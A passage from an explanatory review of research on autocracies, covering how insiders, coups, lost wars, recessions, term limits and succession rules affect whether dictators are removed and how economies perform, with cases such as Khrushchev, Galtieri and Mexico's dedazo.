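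Besley and Kudamatsu identified 30 autocratic regimes in which a leader died or became incapacitated in this way, and examined a few closely. In Portugal, António de Oliveira Salazar had been prime minister since 1932 when he suffered a stroke and fell into a coma in September 1968. The president, a retired admiral, consulted a council of prominent figures and ten days later appointed Marcello Caetano, who governed until 1974. Besley and Kudamatsu regard the armed forces as the selectorate because the president could dismiss the prime minister and was always a military man. The historian Kenneth Maxwell described the dictatorship as mainly civilian, but wrote that Caetano got the job on condition that he accept the military's position on Portugal's African territories.

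Field Marshal Sarit Thanarat, who had seized power in Thailand in a bloodless coup in 1958, died of heart and lung disease in December 1963. The king appointed Sarit's deputy, Thanom Kittikachorn, also an officer, as prime minister, so the king and the army remained in charge. Ten years later the army showed it could also bring down a prime minister, when it refused to suppress student demonstrations and Thanom fled the country.

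Both countries grew by more than 5% a year under these regimes. In Guinea, by contrast, income per person fell by 0.67% a year before officers seized power in 1984, eight days after Sékou Touré's death. Life expectancy was almost 15 years lower than the country's income would predict, and primary school enrolment was 45 percentage points lower.

The contrast looks weaker when the rest of the 30 regimes are included. Thirteen of them, including Guinea, missed the top fifth on each of the three measures for which data exist. By Besley and Kudamatsu's dates, ten of these thirteen kept the same basic political rules for at least five years after the leader's death. Liberia's regime, for example, lasted nine years after President William Tubman died in 1971, although incomes were falling by more than 1% a year. In Egypt, the officers' regime kept power when Vice-President Anwar Sadat succeeded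 Gamal Abdel Nasser in 1970. Kenya's regime was reclassified a year after Jomo Kenyatta died in 1978, but his vice-president and party had kept control. Spain is an exception in the other direction, because it performed very well under Franco but became a democracy after he died.

These cases do not refute the model, because a leader may repress or bribe even secure insiders. But they show that a ruling group's survival after its leader's death is weak evidence that it could have disciplined him while he was alive. For example, a vice-president might take over smoothly when the president dies but never have dared to try to remove him.

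### The personalist penalty

More recent research focuses on how much power a ruler has rather than how often rulers change. In *The Personalist Penalty* (2025, revised January 2026), Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu compared growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. On average, democracies grew by 2.4% a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31% and personalist autocracies by 1.37%. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

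Those averages could mislead. Personalist rulers may be more common in countries that would have grown slowly anyway, and they may take power during a slump. Blattman and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself as it moved between types of regime, using the following model:

log GDP per person = a × (autocracy) + p × (personalist autocracy) + the effect of GDP in each of the previous four years + country effect + year effect.

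"Autocracy" equals 1 in any autocracy, and "personalist autocracy" equals 1 only in a personalist one. So a is the gap between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and p is the further gap between personalist and institutionalised autocracies. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect removes worldwide booms and slumps. Including GDP from the previous four years accounts for regimes' tendency to change after a downturn.

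Blattman and colleagues ran the model seven times with six measures of personalism, using the power consolidation index twice, on two different lists of autocracies. That index draws on factors including how many offices the ruler holds, whether relatives hold office and whether a party or army can restrain the ruler. The other measures come from different research teams and emphasise different aspects of personalism.

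| Measure of personalism | Estimated first-year effect on GDP (p) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation, first list of autocracies | -0.99% | Yes |
| Power consolidation, second list of autocracies | -1.10% | Yes |
| Number of bodies able to veto policy | -0.86% | Yes |
| Regimes that experts class as personalist | -0.64% | No |
| Ruler's hold over the party and security forces | +0.12% | No |
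| Limits on the executive | +0.06% | No |
| Concentration of power in the executive, mainly in law | +0.23% | No |

The penalty is about 1% of GDP in the first year after a change from institutionalised to personalist rule. The gap between institutionalised autocracies and democracies is not significant in any of the seven runs. Blattman and colleagues conclude that any growth penalty from autocracy is concentrated in personalist regimes.

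Three of the seven results are significant, but two of those three use the same index, so only two of the six measures of personalism produce a significant penalty. The measures are also inconsistent about which autocracies are personalist. Among autocracies, the correlations between the six measures range from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are around 0.2. Correlations between different measures of autocracy are much higher, from 0.73 to 0.92. All six measures class Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist for most of his rule, but their classifications of China under Mao differ.

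The conflicting results seem to depend more on how personalism is defined than on which countries each data set covers. The estimates barely change when Blattman and colleagues restrict one measure to the countries and years available for another. The source of the GDP figures also matters. With most of the other GDP series they tried, the penalty for personalism estimated from experts' classifications becomes larger and statistically significant. With three of them, the measure of concentrated executive power gives personalist autocracies a significant advantage over institutionalised ones.

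A causal reading also requires that, after controlling for a country's recent income, nothing else affects both its type of regime and its later growth. A ruler who sees a crisis coming and seizes more power before it arrives would break that assumption, because the crisis rather than the power grab would then cause the economy to shrink. Blattman and colleagues urge caution about causal claims from such comparisons.

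Blattman and colleagues' data end in 2010, and the power consolidation index ends in 2008, so they miss the period in which Xi Jinping in China and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey did most to concentrate power in their own hands. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, used a related method on data up to 2024, but divided countries into democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes, which mix features of both. They found that hybrid regimes have about 20% lower GDP per person. Blattman and colleagues found in their older data that the difference between hybrid and full autocracies does not explain the personalist penalty. The two findings may overlap, since some hybrid regimes have very powerful leaders, as Venezuela did under Hugo Chávez.

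### Which constraints help

The personalist penalty is evidence that constraints on leaders help, but it is weaker evidence that being able to remove them does, because a constraint can help even if nobody can depose the leader. For example, an investor may build a factory because a ruling party would stop the president from seizing it. Blattman and colleagues find some support for this investment explanation. When they measure personalism by power consolidation, personalist autocracies have less private investment, lower productivity and more riots than institutionalised ones, but about the same public investment.

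When personalism is measured instead by the number of bodies able to veto policy, personalist autocracies have lower school enrolment, higher child mortality and more civil war. These results are closer to Besley and Kudamatsu's model, in which an undisciplined leader neglects policies that would benefit everyone. Neither measure shows a clear link between personalism and inflation, trade or market reforms.

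The penalty remains when Blattman and colleagues control for how long each leader has been in office and for new types of regime often arriving with new leaders. This suggests that something about concentrated power causes harm beyond the effects of long tenure or a change of leader. It does not show whether the harm arises because no one else can veto policy or because no one can remove the ruler.

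Knutsen used a much longer record, going back to the early nineteenth century, and compared growth within each country five years after measuring its institutions. Economies grew about one percentage point a year more slowly under personalist regimes than under single-party regimes. Growth was slightly slower still under monarchies, although earlier research on recent decades had found that they protect property well.

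Moving from the lowest to the highest score for party institutionalisation was associated with 1.8 percentage points more growth a year. The score covers such things as permanent organisation, committed activists and disciplined voting. Having a legislature was also associated with somewhat faster growth. Stronger legislative constraints on the ruler, however, were associated with slower growth, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Knutsen calls some of these results surprising, because influential research treats legislative limits on rulers as a key to development, and a 2008 study by the political scientist Joseph Wright found that binding legislatures helped autocracies grow.

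One possible reason is that an autocratic legislature can question ministers and delay laws without a say in who leads the country, whereas a ruling party may choose the leader and offer its members a career after he has gone. That would fit selectorate theory. But Knutsen's party measure does not record whether a party can remove its leader, and a well-organised party could raise growth in other ways, such as by encouraging politicians to plan further ahead. Knutsen also finds that autocracies with larger support coalitions do not grow faster. This counts against the prediction that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues drew from the $1,000 example, although Knutsen's data on coalition size end in 1920.

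### How much difference a leader makes

Removing a bad leader can help the economy only if leaders affect it. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether they do in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such a death has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is likely to reflect the change of leader. As Knutsen reports, they found that growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. The effect was stronger for autocrats who faced fewer constraints.

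The changes went in both directions. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, put Jones and Olken's estimate of the standard deviation in leaders' effects on growth at about 1.5 percentage points a year. If these effects follow a normal distribution, as Jones and Olken assumed, about one leader in six lowers growth by more than that and about one in six raises it by more. A country with a very bad ruler can gain a lot from replacing him, but a country with an average leader is as likely to do worse as better under a new one drawn at random.

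The result about autocrats is well known, but it depends on which version of the GDP data is used. Easterly and Pennings (2017) note in *Shrinking dictators* that Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2013 with the next version of the same data and found the opposite, that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not. The analysis relies on a small number of leaders' deaths, including those of only 22 democratic leaders in the original study, so revisions to a few countries' figures can change the result.

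Even if leaders matter, it is hard to tell which ones are good. Easterly and Pennings borrowed a method for judging schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher whose class does well may be excellent, but may also have had able pupils or good luck, so researchers using the method credit the teacher with only part of the difference. Easterly and Pennings compared growth under each national leader with growth under the country's other leaders, allowing for how erratic the economy is.

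Their typical figures show how little a good record proves. Suppose that leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, lasting differences between countries have one of 1 point, and yearly luck has one of 5. A leader governs for eight years, and growth is 3 points above the regional average. If nothing is known about growth under the country's other leaders, the share of the 3 points to credit to this leader is

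1.5² / (1.5² + 1² + 5²/8) = 0.35.

The best estimate of the leader's contribution is therefore about 1 percentage point a year, with a 95% range from roughly -1.3 to 3.5. Eight years of excellent growth would not rule out that the leader had held the economy back.

Easterly and Pennings applied the method to 650 leaders who had governed for at least three years. They could distinguish the effect from zero for only about 45 of them. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive effect. The most clearly negative effect was that of Raoul Cédras, the general whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions. Leaders' effects seem to vary more in autocracies than in democracies, but autocratic economies are also more erratic, so autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a distinguishable effect. Using average growth under a leader to estimate that leader's effect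 produced larger errors than assuming that every leader had no effect.

Luck is therefore a serious problem for Besley and Kudamatsu's theory, because their model leaves it out. Insiders who judged by growth would often remove an unlucky leader and keep a lucky one, so good policy would do little to protect a leader's job. But insiders also have information that GDP figures don't include. They may know that a minister took a bribe or that the president ignored warnings of a famine. The threat of removal is likely to work better against such failures than against slow growth, which has many possible causes.

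Luck also affects which autocracies count as successful, because Besley and Kudamatsu ranked regimes by average growth and included some that lasted only five or six years. Such random errors would normally make a link between turnover and growth harder to detect rather than create one, but they also make any single regime on the list less reliable as evidence.

Studies of coups come closest to testing whether a forced change of leader helps by itself. Easterly and Pennings cite the economist Erik Meyersson, who found in 2016 that successful coups tend to reduce growth in democracies but have no clear effect in autocracies. The result for autocracies is an average that may combine large effects in both directions, because some coups remove a disastrous ruler and others install one. Replacing leaders would improve an autocracy's performance on average only if insiders removed bad leaders more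 often than good ones.

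## Do insiders remove leaders after failures?

We can check whether insiders remove the right leaders by looking at who loses office after a clear failure. Nyrup's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat* (2020), does this by following 180 autocrats from the first year in which GDP per person fell by 3% or more under their rule. After a slump of that size, every insider learns at the same time that the leader is failing, which should make it easier for them to act together.

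### Rulers after a recession

Recessions are easy to date, but the strength of insiders is hard to observe. Nyrup measures it through ministers' careers, drawing on the political theorist Hannah Arendt's argument that isolated people are powerless. A ruler who keeps sacking and reshuffling ministers prevents them from forming the ties they would need to move against him. Nyrup collected the careers of more than 50,000 cabinet members in 177 countries between 1966 and 2016, using directories that the CIA compiled for American officials, and calculated

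relative experience = average years in government of senior ministers / years the leader has ruled.

If a leader has ruled for ten years and the ministers have served for an average of five, the figure is 0.5. Lee Kuan Yew kept much the same cabinet in Singapore for most of his rule, so his ministers' experience grew with his own. Qaddafi began replacing his colleagues soon after taking power in Libya and kept doing so.

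A ruler may also fear people outside the regime, so Nyrup added expert ratings of how freely citizens can organise. Rulers above the median on either measure count as constrained from that side, whether inside or outside the regime. The comparison leaves out countries that earn more than a fifth of GDP from natural resources, because their rulers can pay for repression without much help.

| Insiders | Civil society | Rulers still in office two years after the recession |
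|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 80% |
| Strong | Weak | about 50% |
| Weak | Strong | about 50% |
| Strong | Strong | 38% |

These differences are large, but constrained rulers might be less secure even in years without a recession. This is a serious worry because Nyrup measures insiders' strength by their relative experience, which falls almost automatically the longer a ruler stays in power (its correlation with time in office is -0.85). The rulers with "strong" insiders therefore include many newcomers, who are easier to topple anyway.

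Nyrup therefore repeated the comparison for 315 autocrats, starting from their second year in power, whether or not there was a recession. Survival again differed between the groups, but this time rulers with strong insiders and a weak civil society were the safest. Among 149 democratic leaders who went through a recession, survival did not differ between the same groups.

A stricter test pairs each ruler who suffered a recession with one who did not but who had been in office about as long and faced similar constraints. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one shown if recessions made no difference.

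| Fall in GDP per person | Leaders | Rulers with weak insiders and weak civil society | Rulers constrained from at least one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3% | 180 | Survived longer than their matches (p = 0.0009) | No clear difference (p = 0.22) |
| Over 6% | 113 | No clear difference (p = 0.14) | Fell sooner than their matches (p = 0.03) |
| Over 10% | 62 | No clear difference (p = 0.59) | Fell sooner than their matches (p = 0.02) |

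Deep recessions, but not moderate ones, thus seem to weaken constrained rulers' hold on power. Unconstrained rulers did better after a moderate recession than they would have done without one. Nyrup suggests that a crisis gives such a ruler an excuse to replace competent subordinates with loyal ones, and may weaken his opponents more than it weakens him.

The result for unconstrained rulers is also the strongest of the six. The two results for constrained rulers would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for running six tests. They also group rulers who faced strong insiders with rulers who faced only a strong civil society, so they cannot show that insiders, rather than civil society, punished the rulers.

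Nyrup's regressions separate the two by using yearly data and comparing each country with itself in other years. An autocrat has roughly a one in ten chance of losing office in a given year, and a severe recession raises that chance by 4 or 5 percentage points the following year. The increase is larger where ministers have more experience, after controlling for income, population and similar factors. Nyrup's coefficients imply an increase of about 7 points if ministers have served as long as the leader and about 2 points if they have served half as long, at an average level of civil society.

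This finding is fragile. Without the controls, the effect of ministers' experience is no longer statistically significant. In a second type of model, which estimates how long leaders last, it is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Nyrup reports in the text that civil society is the significant factor in that model, but the accompanying table shows the opposite.

The regressions also count every change of leader, including deaths, planned handovers and popular revolts. They therefore give some support to the claim that leaders with experienced cabinets are more likely to leave office after a recession, but they do not show who removed those leaders.

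### The same ruler with weaker insiders

If the threat of removal disciplines rulers, a ruler should govern worse as his insiders grow weaker. Nyrup tested this by comparing each autocrat with himself in other years, which rules out explanations based on his character or lasting features of his country. Where civil society is of average strength, economic growth is about 0.8 percentage points lower the year after ministers' relative experience is half as high. The link is strongest where civil society is weak, which suggests that insiders and civil society can each restrain a ruler when the other cannot.

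Growth tends to decline the longer an autocrat rules. In Nyrup's data, that decline disappears once the models include the strength of insiders and of civil society, so growth need not decline under a long-serving ruler who keeps his colleagues. The link between ministers' experience and growth does not appear in democracies.

The pattern does not hold in the resource-rich autocracies that Nyrup set aside, where stronger insiders were, if anything, associated with lower growth. Across all autocracies, the relationship is too weak to distinguish from zero. A ruler who sees trouble coming may also fire his ministers first, in which case the trouble would explain both the firings and the poor growth. Nyrup reduces this problem, but does not solve it, by looking at growth a year after measuring the cabinet. He warns against reading the relationship as causal.

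### Lost wars

Military defeat is easier to recognise than economic mismanagement, and it can usually be traced to someone's decision to fight. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks studied which autocrats are punished for losing wars. She sorts autocracies by whether a domestic elite can remove the leader and whether civilians or soldiers are in charge. In a "machine", such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, a civilian leader answers to other civilians. In a "junta", the leader answers to military officers. "Bosses", such as Stalin, are civilian leaders whom no domestic elite can remove, and "strongmen" are their military counterparts.

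*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a discussion between Weeks and four other political scientists, describes the design and results of Weeks's book. Leaders of machines and juntas lost office after a defeat at roughly the same rate as democratic leaders. Bosses and strongmen were far more likely to stay in office after one, although they also lost more of the wars they entered. Machines started no more military disputes than democracies did, as one would expect if the threat of removal makes leaders cautious. The data on who starts conflicts cover the years after 1945, and the data on who wins them also include the period between the world wars.

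The evidence on juntas is thin. Weeks counts eight wars fought by juntas, four of them by Japan, and juntas lost three of the eight. The classification also leaves out many stable autocracies, mostly monarchies, which account for 1,446 years of rule, compared with 2,053 for the four types combined. More than 60% of the machines' years belong to communist states, so ideology might explain their caution. But Alex Weisiger, a roundtable participant, found in a preliminary check that the result seemed to come mainly from the non-communist machines.

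Later work considers whether the leader was to blame for the war. Sarah Croco counts leaders as culpable if they were in office when the war began, or if they took over during it and had political ties to a culpable predecessor. She finds that domestic audiences punish leaders who lose only if they are culpable. *War outcomes and leader tenure*, which Croco wrote with Weeks, extends this to autocracies. Defeat shortened the rule of culpable autocrats whom insiders could remove, but not of autocrats who were hard to remove, culpable or not. Insiders therefore seem to distinguish between leaders who chose a war and leaders who inherited one, which partly answers the worry that they sack leaders for bad luck.

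Fear of removal can also make leaders reckless. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that the result of an international dispute matters more to a leader's survival where people replace leaders by violence, because a war changes how much force the leader commands at home. A leader who expects to be overthrown anyway may gamble on a victory, since winning might save him and defeat can leave him little worse off than he already expected to be.

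### Galtieri and the Falklands

General Leopoldo Galtieri became president of Argentina in December 1981, leading a junta of the chiefs of the three armed services. In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims. British forces recaptured the islands on 14 June, and Galtieri's fellow generals forced him out within days.

Few cases show failure leading to removal so directly. But Hein Goemans argues in Reiter and colleagues' roundtable that insiders also helped cause the failure. The navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, had backed Galtieri for president on condition that he act on the islands, and further delay would have broken their pact. On this account, Galtieri invaded partly because a colleague could have helped bring him down.

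Weeks instead attributes the invasion to officers' readiness to use force, and doubts that Galtieri feared punishment, since few of his immediate predecessors had been punished. Goemans replies that among the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 10% of those who left in a regular way were punished, while 76% of those who left irregularly were punished, mostly by exile.

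According to Weisiger, the Falklands invasion was not an obvious blunder when Argentina's junta decided on it. The British government had privately said it would give up the islands if their inhabitants agreed, and recapturing them would require Britain to land troops thousands of miles from home.

Removing Galtieri did not save the regime. The military handed power to an elected government in 1983, and a court later sentenced Galtieri to prison for his conduct of the war. Besley and Kudamatsu's condition seems to imply that insiders in such a weak position should have kept him, but their model assumes that keeping a failed leader is safe, which is hardly true after a lost war.

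Suppose that the ruling group keeps power with probability k if it keeps the leader, and with probability s, as before, if it removes him. Insiders then remove him if

(k - s)T < kqD.

The left side is the extra risk to their spoils from removing him. The right side is the expected gain from better policy, multiplied by k because the country gets a new leader anyway if the group loses power. In the earlier example, insiders with s = 0.6 tolerated a failing leader. With the same q, D and T, they would remove him once k fell below 0.8. A disaster can therefore lead even insecure insiders to remove a leader, if it makes keeping him more dangerous than replacing him.

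### Khrushchev in 1957 and 1964

Soviet leaders tried to depose Khrushchev twice, and the difference between the attempts shows who had the power to decide whether he stayed. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, wanted him out. They included Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, two of Stalin's closest associates, who had reason to resent Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin the year before.

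Khrushchev refused to go, insisting that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him. The committee had more than a hundred members, all senior officials, and many were regional party secretaries who owed him their promotion. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, used military aircraft to bring members to Moscow, where the committee backed Khrushchev and expelled his main opponents from the leadership.

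The plotters of 1964 prepared better. Brezhnev and his allies sounded out Central Committee members in advance and had the head of the KGB on their side. In October they called Khrushchev back from holiday and pressed him to resign, and the Central Committee approved his resignation without a real debate.

A majority in the Presidium was therefore not enough to remove a leader who could appeal to the Central Committee, and the plotters of 1964 acted only when they expected the Committee to support them. Formal authority was not enough either, since Khrushchev needed the army's aircraft in 1957 and Brezhnev needed the security police in 1964. The Soviet selectorate was the Central Committee together with the few people who could bring its members to a meeting or keep them away.

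By 1964 insiders could blame Khrushchev for many failures. He had withdrawn Soviet missiles from Cuba under American pressure in 1962, and after a poor harvest in 1963 the government had to buy grain abroad. But he had also threatened officials' careers. In 1962 he split most regional party organisations into separate branches for industry and agriculture, which cut the authority of the regional secretaries. Rules adopted in 1961 required regular turnover in party committees. His successors reunited the regional organisations within weeks and dropped the turnover requirement in 1966. Officials then stayed in their posts for years, and the leadership aged.

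The speed of the reversal suggests that the insiders' own grievances mattered at least as much as the harvest. But the split had caused real confusion, so it would be too simple to describe this as self-interested officials defeating a reformer.

### Whose losses insiders correct

Khrushchev's fall illustrates an objection to relying on insiders: they may punish a leader for harming them but ignore the harm he does to everyone else. If so, they could use their power to protect a bad policy that suits them, or to remove a leader who tries to change it. In China, party elders forced out two reform-minded general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989.

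Imperial Japan is an even clearer example. Under the constitution of 1889, the army or navy could bring down a civilian government by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one. Alexander Downes notes in the roundtable that the armed forces used this power several times, including in 1912, 1937 and 1940. In 1931 the army began a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders, and the government could not stop it. A leader in such a system risks his job by opposing a war, so accountability to insiders makes him more aggressive.

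Nyrup's figures on health and education also support the objection. Under the same ruler, infant mortality fell faster and primary school enrolment improved more when civil society was stronger, but the strength of insiders made no such difference. This matches Besley and Kudamatsu's results for leadership turnover.

Nyrup looked more closely at Kyrgyzstan, where protesters drove out President Askar Akayev in 2005 and another authoritarian government took over. Kyrgyzstan then spent more on health care and education than a weighted combination of similar countries, although child mortality and enrolment barely improved. Public anger appears to have changed the government's priorities, which a quarrel among insiders might not have done.

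Some failures hurt insiders as well as the public. A lost war can end officers' careers and expose the regime to revolt, and a deep recession reduces the money that insiders share. Insiders then have their own motive to remove a leader whose departure would also benefit the public. This may be why constrained rulers in Nyrup's matched comparison fell sooner only after declines of more than 6%, though the tests cannot establish the reason.

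Many disasters harm the public without threatening insiders. A famine in a distant province, for example, may never reach the capital. Insiders who act only once a disaster threatens them will also act late, after the public has suffered much of the harm.

### The costs of removal by force

Insiders may hesitate even when a leader's failures hurt them, because a failed attempt to remove the leader is dangerous. In Nyrup's data, autocrats replaced about 23% of their senior ministers in a year without a failed coup and 37% after one. After adjusting for other kinds of unrest and for differences between countries and years, the increase was between 7 and 11 percentage points. Civil wars and strikes had no consistent effect, so rulers seem to be reacting to a threat from inside the regime.

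Leaders are selective about which ministers they sack. The newest ministers faced the largest increase in risk, while those with more than twelve years in government were no more likely to lose their posts than usual. Long service may make a minister too powerful to sack, or it may show that he is loyal. Nyrup cannot tell which. The same problem affects the main measure of insiders' strength, because a cabinet of loyal veterans would score as highly as one able to depose the leader.

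Even a successful coup can leave insiders weaker. Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, studied military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. Both successful and failed coups temporarily reduced insiders' ability to act together against the ruler, which gave the new or surviving dictator a chance to concentrate power. Insiders who remove one bad leader by force may therefore find it harder to restrain the next.

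Economic growth after a coup depends on how much of the government survives. Nyrup compared average growth in the three years before and after each of 104 successful coups. Overall, the coups made no difference to growth. They were associated with annual growth about 4 percentage points higher when the whole cabinet stayed in place, and an estimated 1 point lower when the new leader replaced everyone. The gain is statistically significant only when fewer than 15% of ministers lost their posts.

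A coup that leaves the government intact comes closest to the removals in Besley and Kudamatsu's model. The estimate may be too favourable, because coups often follow a slump from which the economy would have recovered anyway. Only 19 of the 104 coups left most of the cabinet in their posts.

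## Can term limits and collective leadership bind an autocrat?

Insiders who remove a leader by force take a serious risk and often end up weaker. They would do better with term limits, which require every leader to leave on a known date. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, found term limits in the constitutions of at least 40% of autocracies, both during the Cold War and after it. It is unclear why a leader would ever obey them, since no independent court can make him.

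### Why a rule can matter without a court

An insider who is thinking of moving against the leader has to guess what his colleagues will do. Suppose that joining a successful removal is worth g to him and joining a failed one costs him L. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above

L / (g + L).

If g is 20 and L is 80, an insider needs to be at least 80% sure. After an ambiguous move, such as a promotion in the security services, he cannot tell how many colleagues are alarmed. A term limit removes much of this doubt because everyone knows the date and knows that the others know it too. If the leader is still in office the next day, each insider can expect the rest to draw the same conclusion at the same time.

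A ruler may even want to be constrained. In a 2008 model by Roger Myerson, which Meng and colleagues summarise, a ruler needs supporters to do something risky, such as fight off an invader, and promises to reward them afterwards. Once the invader has gone, he would rather keep the money. His supporters foresee this and refuse to fight. He can solve this by setting up a court or parliament where they talk to one another. If he cheats one of them, the others find out and can punish him together, so they can believe his promise.

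The same logic explains how a term limit can go unenforced. If insiders expect one another to do nothing when the leader's term runs out, each of them is safest doing nothing. Constitutional wording helps only if it changes those expectations, which is hard in a country where leaders have broken earlier promises. Sudan's military, for example, promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, and Meng and colleagues note that it was still in power in 2022. They also point out that many rulers avoid giving insiders a forum because people who can meet to punish a broken promise can also meet to overthrow a ruler who has kept his word.

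Unlike a threat of removal, even a term limit that works retires good leaders along with bad ones. In the earlier worked example, where half of all potential leaders are good, replacing a bad leader gains 5 on average and replacing a good one loses 5, so forced rotation alone does not improve the average leader. A term limit also creates a last term, in which a bad leader has less to lose. Its main benefit is that a leader who must leave after five or ten years has less time to accumulate power gradually in the way Svolik describes, so insiders are more likely to keep the ability to remove him or his successors.

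### Giving rivals a reason to wait

A fixed exit date can also give ambitious people around the leader a reason to wait instead of attempting a coup. Suppose that a minister values the top job at 100, that a coup would succeed half the time, and that a failed coup would leave him 80 worse off. A coup is then worth 10 to him on average. If the leader intends to stay for life, the minister may have only a 5% chance of succeeding him peacefully, which is worth 5, so he prefers the coup. If the leader must leave soon and the minister is one of five equally strong contenders, waiting is worth 20, so he prefers to wait.

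Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts. They argue that under such rules some members of the elite gain more from waiting than from plotting, which makes it harder for the remaining plotters to organise.

Naming an heir gives that person more to gain from waiting and a reason to defend the leader against other plotters. But the other four contenders then have almost no chance of succeeding peacefully, so a coup becomes their better choice. The heir may also lose patience, since the position brings allies and resources, each year of waiting is a year not spent ruling, and the leader may pick someone else. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, traces this "crown-prince problem" to a 1952 article by John Herz. Zimbabwe's 2017 coup shows the danger from people who are passed over. In Sharman's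 account, Mugabe brought about his own fall by establishing his wife as his successor, which left her rival no route to power except a coup.

European monarchies reduced the problem by making the eldest son heir, since he was usually young enough to wait for his father to die. Sharman cites several studies showing that subjects and relatives were less likely to overthrow monarchs who adopted this rule. The rule offers little help to most modern autocracies because hereditary succession is very rare among them.

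Under Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, a president served a single six-year term and chose his successor from the cabinet, a practice Mexicans called the *dedazo*, or pointing of the finger. He kept three or four ministers apparently in the running and delayed his decision as long as he could. The party then united behind the winner before the losers had time to act. With four equal contenders in the example above, waiting would be worth 25 to each, and by the time three of them learned that they had lost, a coup would have been much less likely to succeed. Sharman counts 11 peaceful handovers between 1934 and 2000.

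The Mexican system ensured that presidents left office, but it gave insiders no regular way to dismiss one during a disastrous term. Mexico had to devalue its currency in 1976 and ran out of money to pay its foreign debts in 1982, each time in a president's final year. World interest rates and oil prices contributed to the 1982 crisis, so the timing is only suggestive evidence for the worry about last terms.

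### Evidence on succession rules

Many autocracies do not have orderly handovers like Mexico's. Meng (2020) calculates in *Constraining Dictatorship* that 44% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful. Her main evidence comes from 46 sub-Saharan African countries, which she followed from independence or majority rule until 2010. According to Wescott's (2021) review of the book, regimes with constitutional succession rules and a real division of senior posts lasted longer, faced fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to hand over power peacefully. Term limits mattered much less, because they do not specify who takes over.

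This finding does not fit well with the simple version of the coordination argument. A term limit may help insiders agree that the leader should go, but they also have to agree on a replacement, and a quarrel over that can be enough to keep him in place. A succession rule identifies the replacement. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, a later article on African autocracies, Meng (2021) found that peaceful transitions were more likely where the constitution made the vice-president the successor. She argues that a vice-president, unlike an heir without a power base, has the resources to deter challengers.

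Meng illustrates the difference with Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single ruling party, an assembly that met and elections held on schedule. Tanzania's constitution eventually set a two-term limit and named the vice-president as successor, and its presidents rarely changed their vice-presidents. Julius Nyerere, the first president, governed for more than twenty years, so the limit restrained only his successors. But he retired in 1985, and his party still rules. When President John Magufuli died in 2021, his vice-president took over as the constitution required.

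Guinea's constitution named no successor to Sékou Touré. He had left the posts of prime minister and defence minister out of his government for more than half his time in office, and the defence ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average. When he died, no civilian had both a recognised claim to succeed him and the means to defend it.

Such comparisons don't show whether the rules prevented coups or secure rulers were more willing to adopt them. Meng argues that weak leaders accept constraints because their rivals can force them to, while founding presidents and successful coup leaders can refuse. If she is right, regimes with succession rules started with a higher risk of coups, which makes their better record stronger evidence that the rules helped.

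Sharman reaches the opposite conclusion. He estimated the risk of a coup in 103 countries using a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, with 2,400 observations, each covering one country in one year. Autocracies with a higher risk were less likely to have a vice-president. This suggests that rulers appoint a potential successor once they feel safe enough to control one. If so, the security attributed to succession rules in earlier studies may have existed before the rules did. This makes the size of the rules' effect uncertain, but it doesn't show that they have no effect, since Sharman tested only whether a vice-presidency exists.

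Succession rules also have little to offer people who want to destroy the regime. A junior officer who hopes to abolish the monarchy, for example, has no reason to wait for the next king. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* distinguishes coups that reshuffle the leadership from coups that replace the whole ruling elite, such as those in Egypt in 1952 and Libya in 1969.

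### How leaders evade term limits

Leaders who want to stay past a term limit usually claim a legal basis for doing so. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 cases since 2000, across 106 countries, in which a president reached the end of the final permitted term. About a third of the presidents tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. All who tried claimed to be following the constitution, and some combined several methods. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded.

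| Method | How often it worked |
|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 60% |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | Every time |
| Persuading a court to reinterpret the limit | All but once |
| Postponing the election | About two-thirds |
| Installing a successor whom the leader can control | One-third |

The coordination argument helps explain this respect for procedure. If a leader changes the limit in advance, nobody can point to a breach when the original date passes. Amendment was the most common method, but it is risky because opponents can organise around a public vote in parliament. A court ruling gives them less warning. The success rates may also reflect differences between the leaders who chose each method, since a president who controls the highest court is probably strong in other ways.

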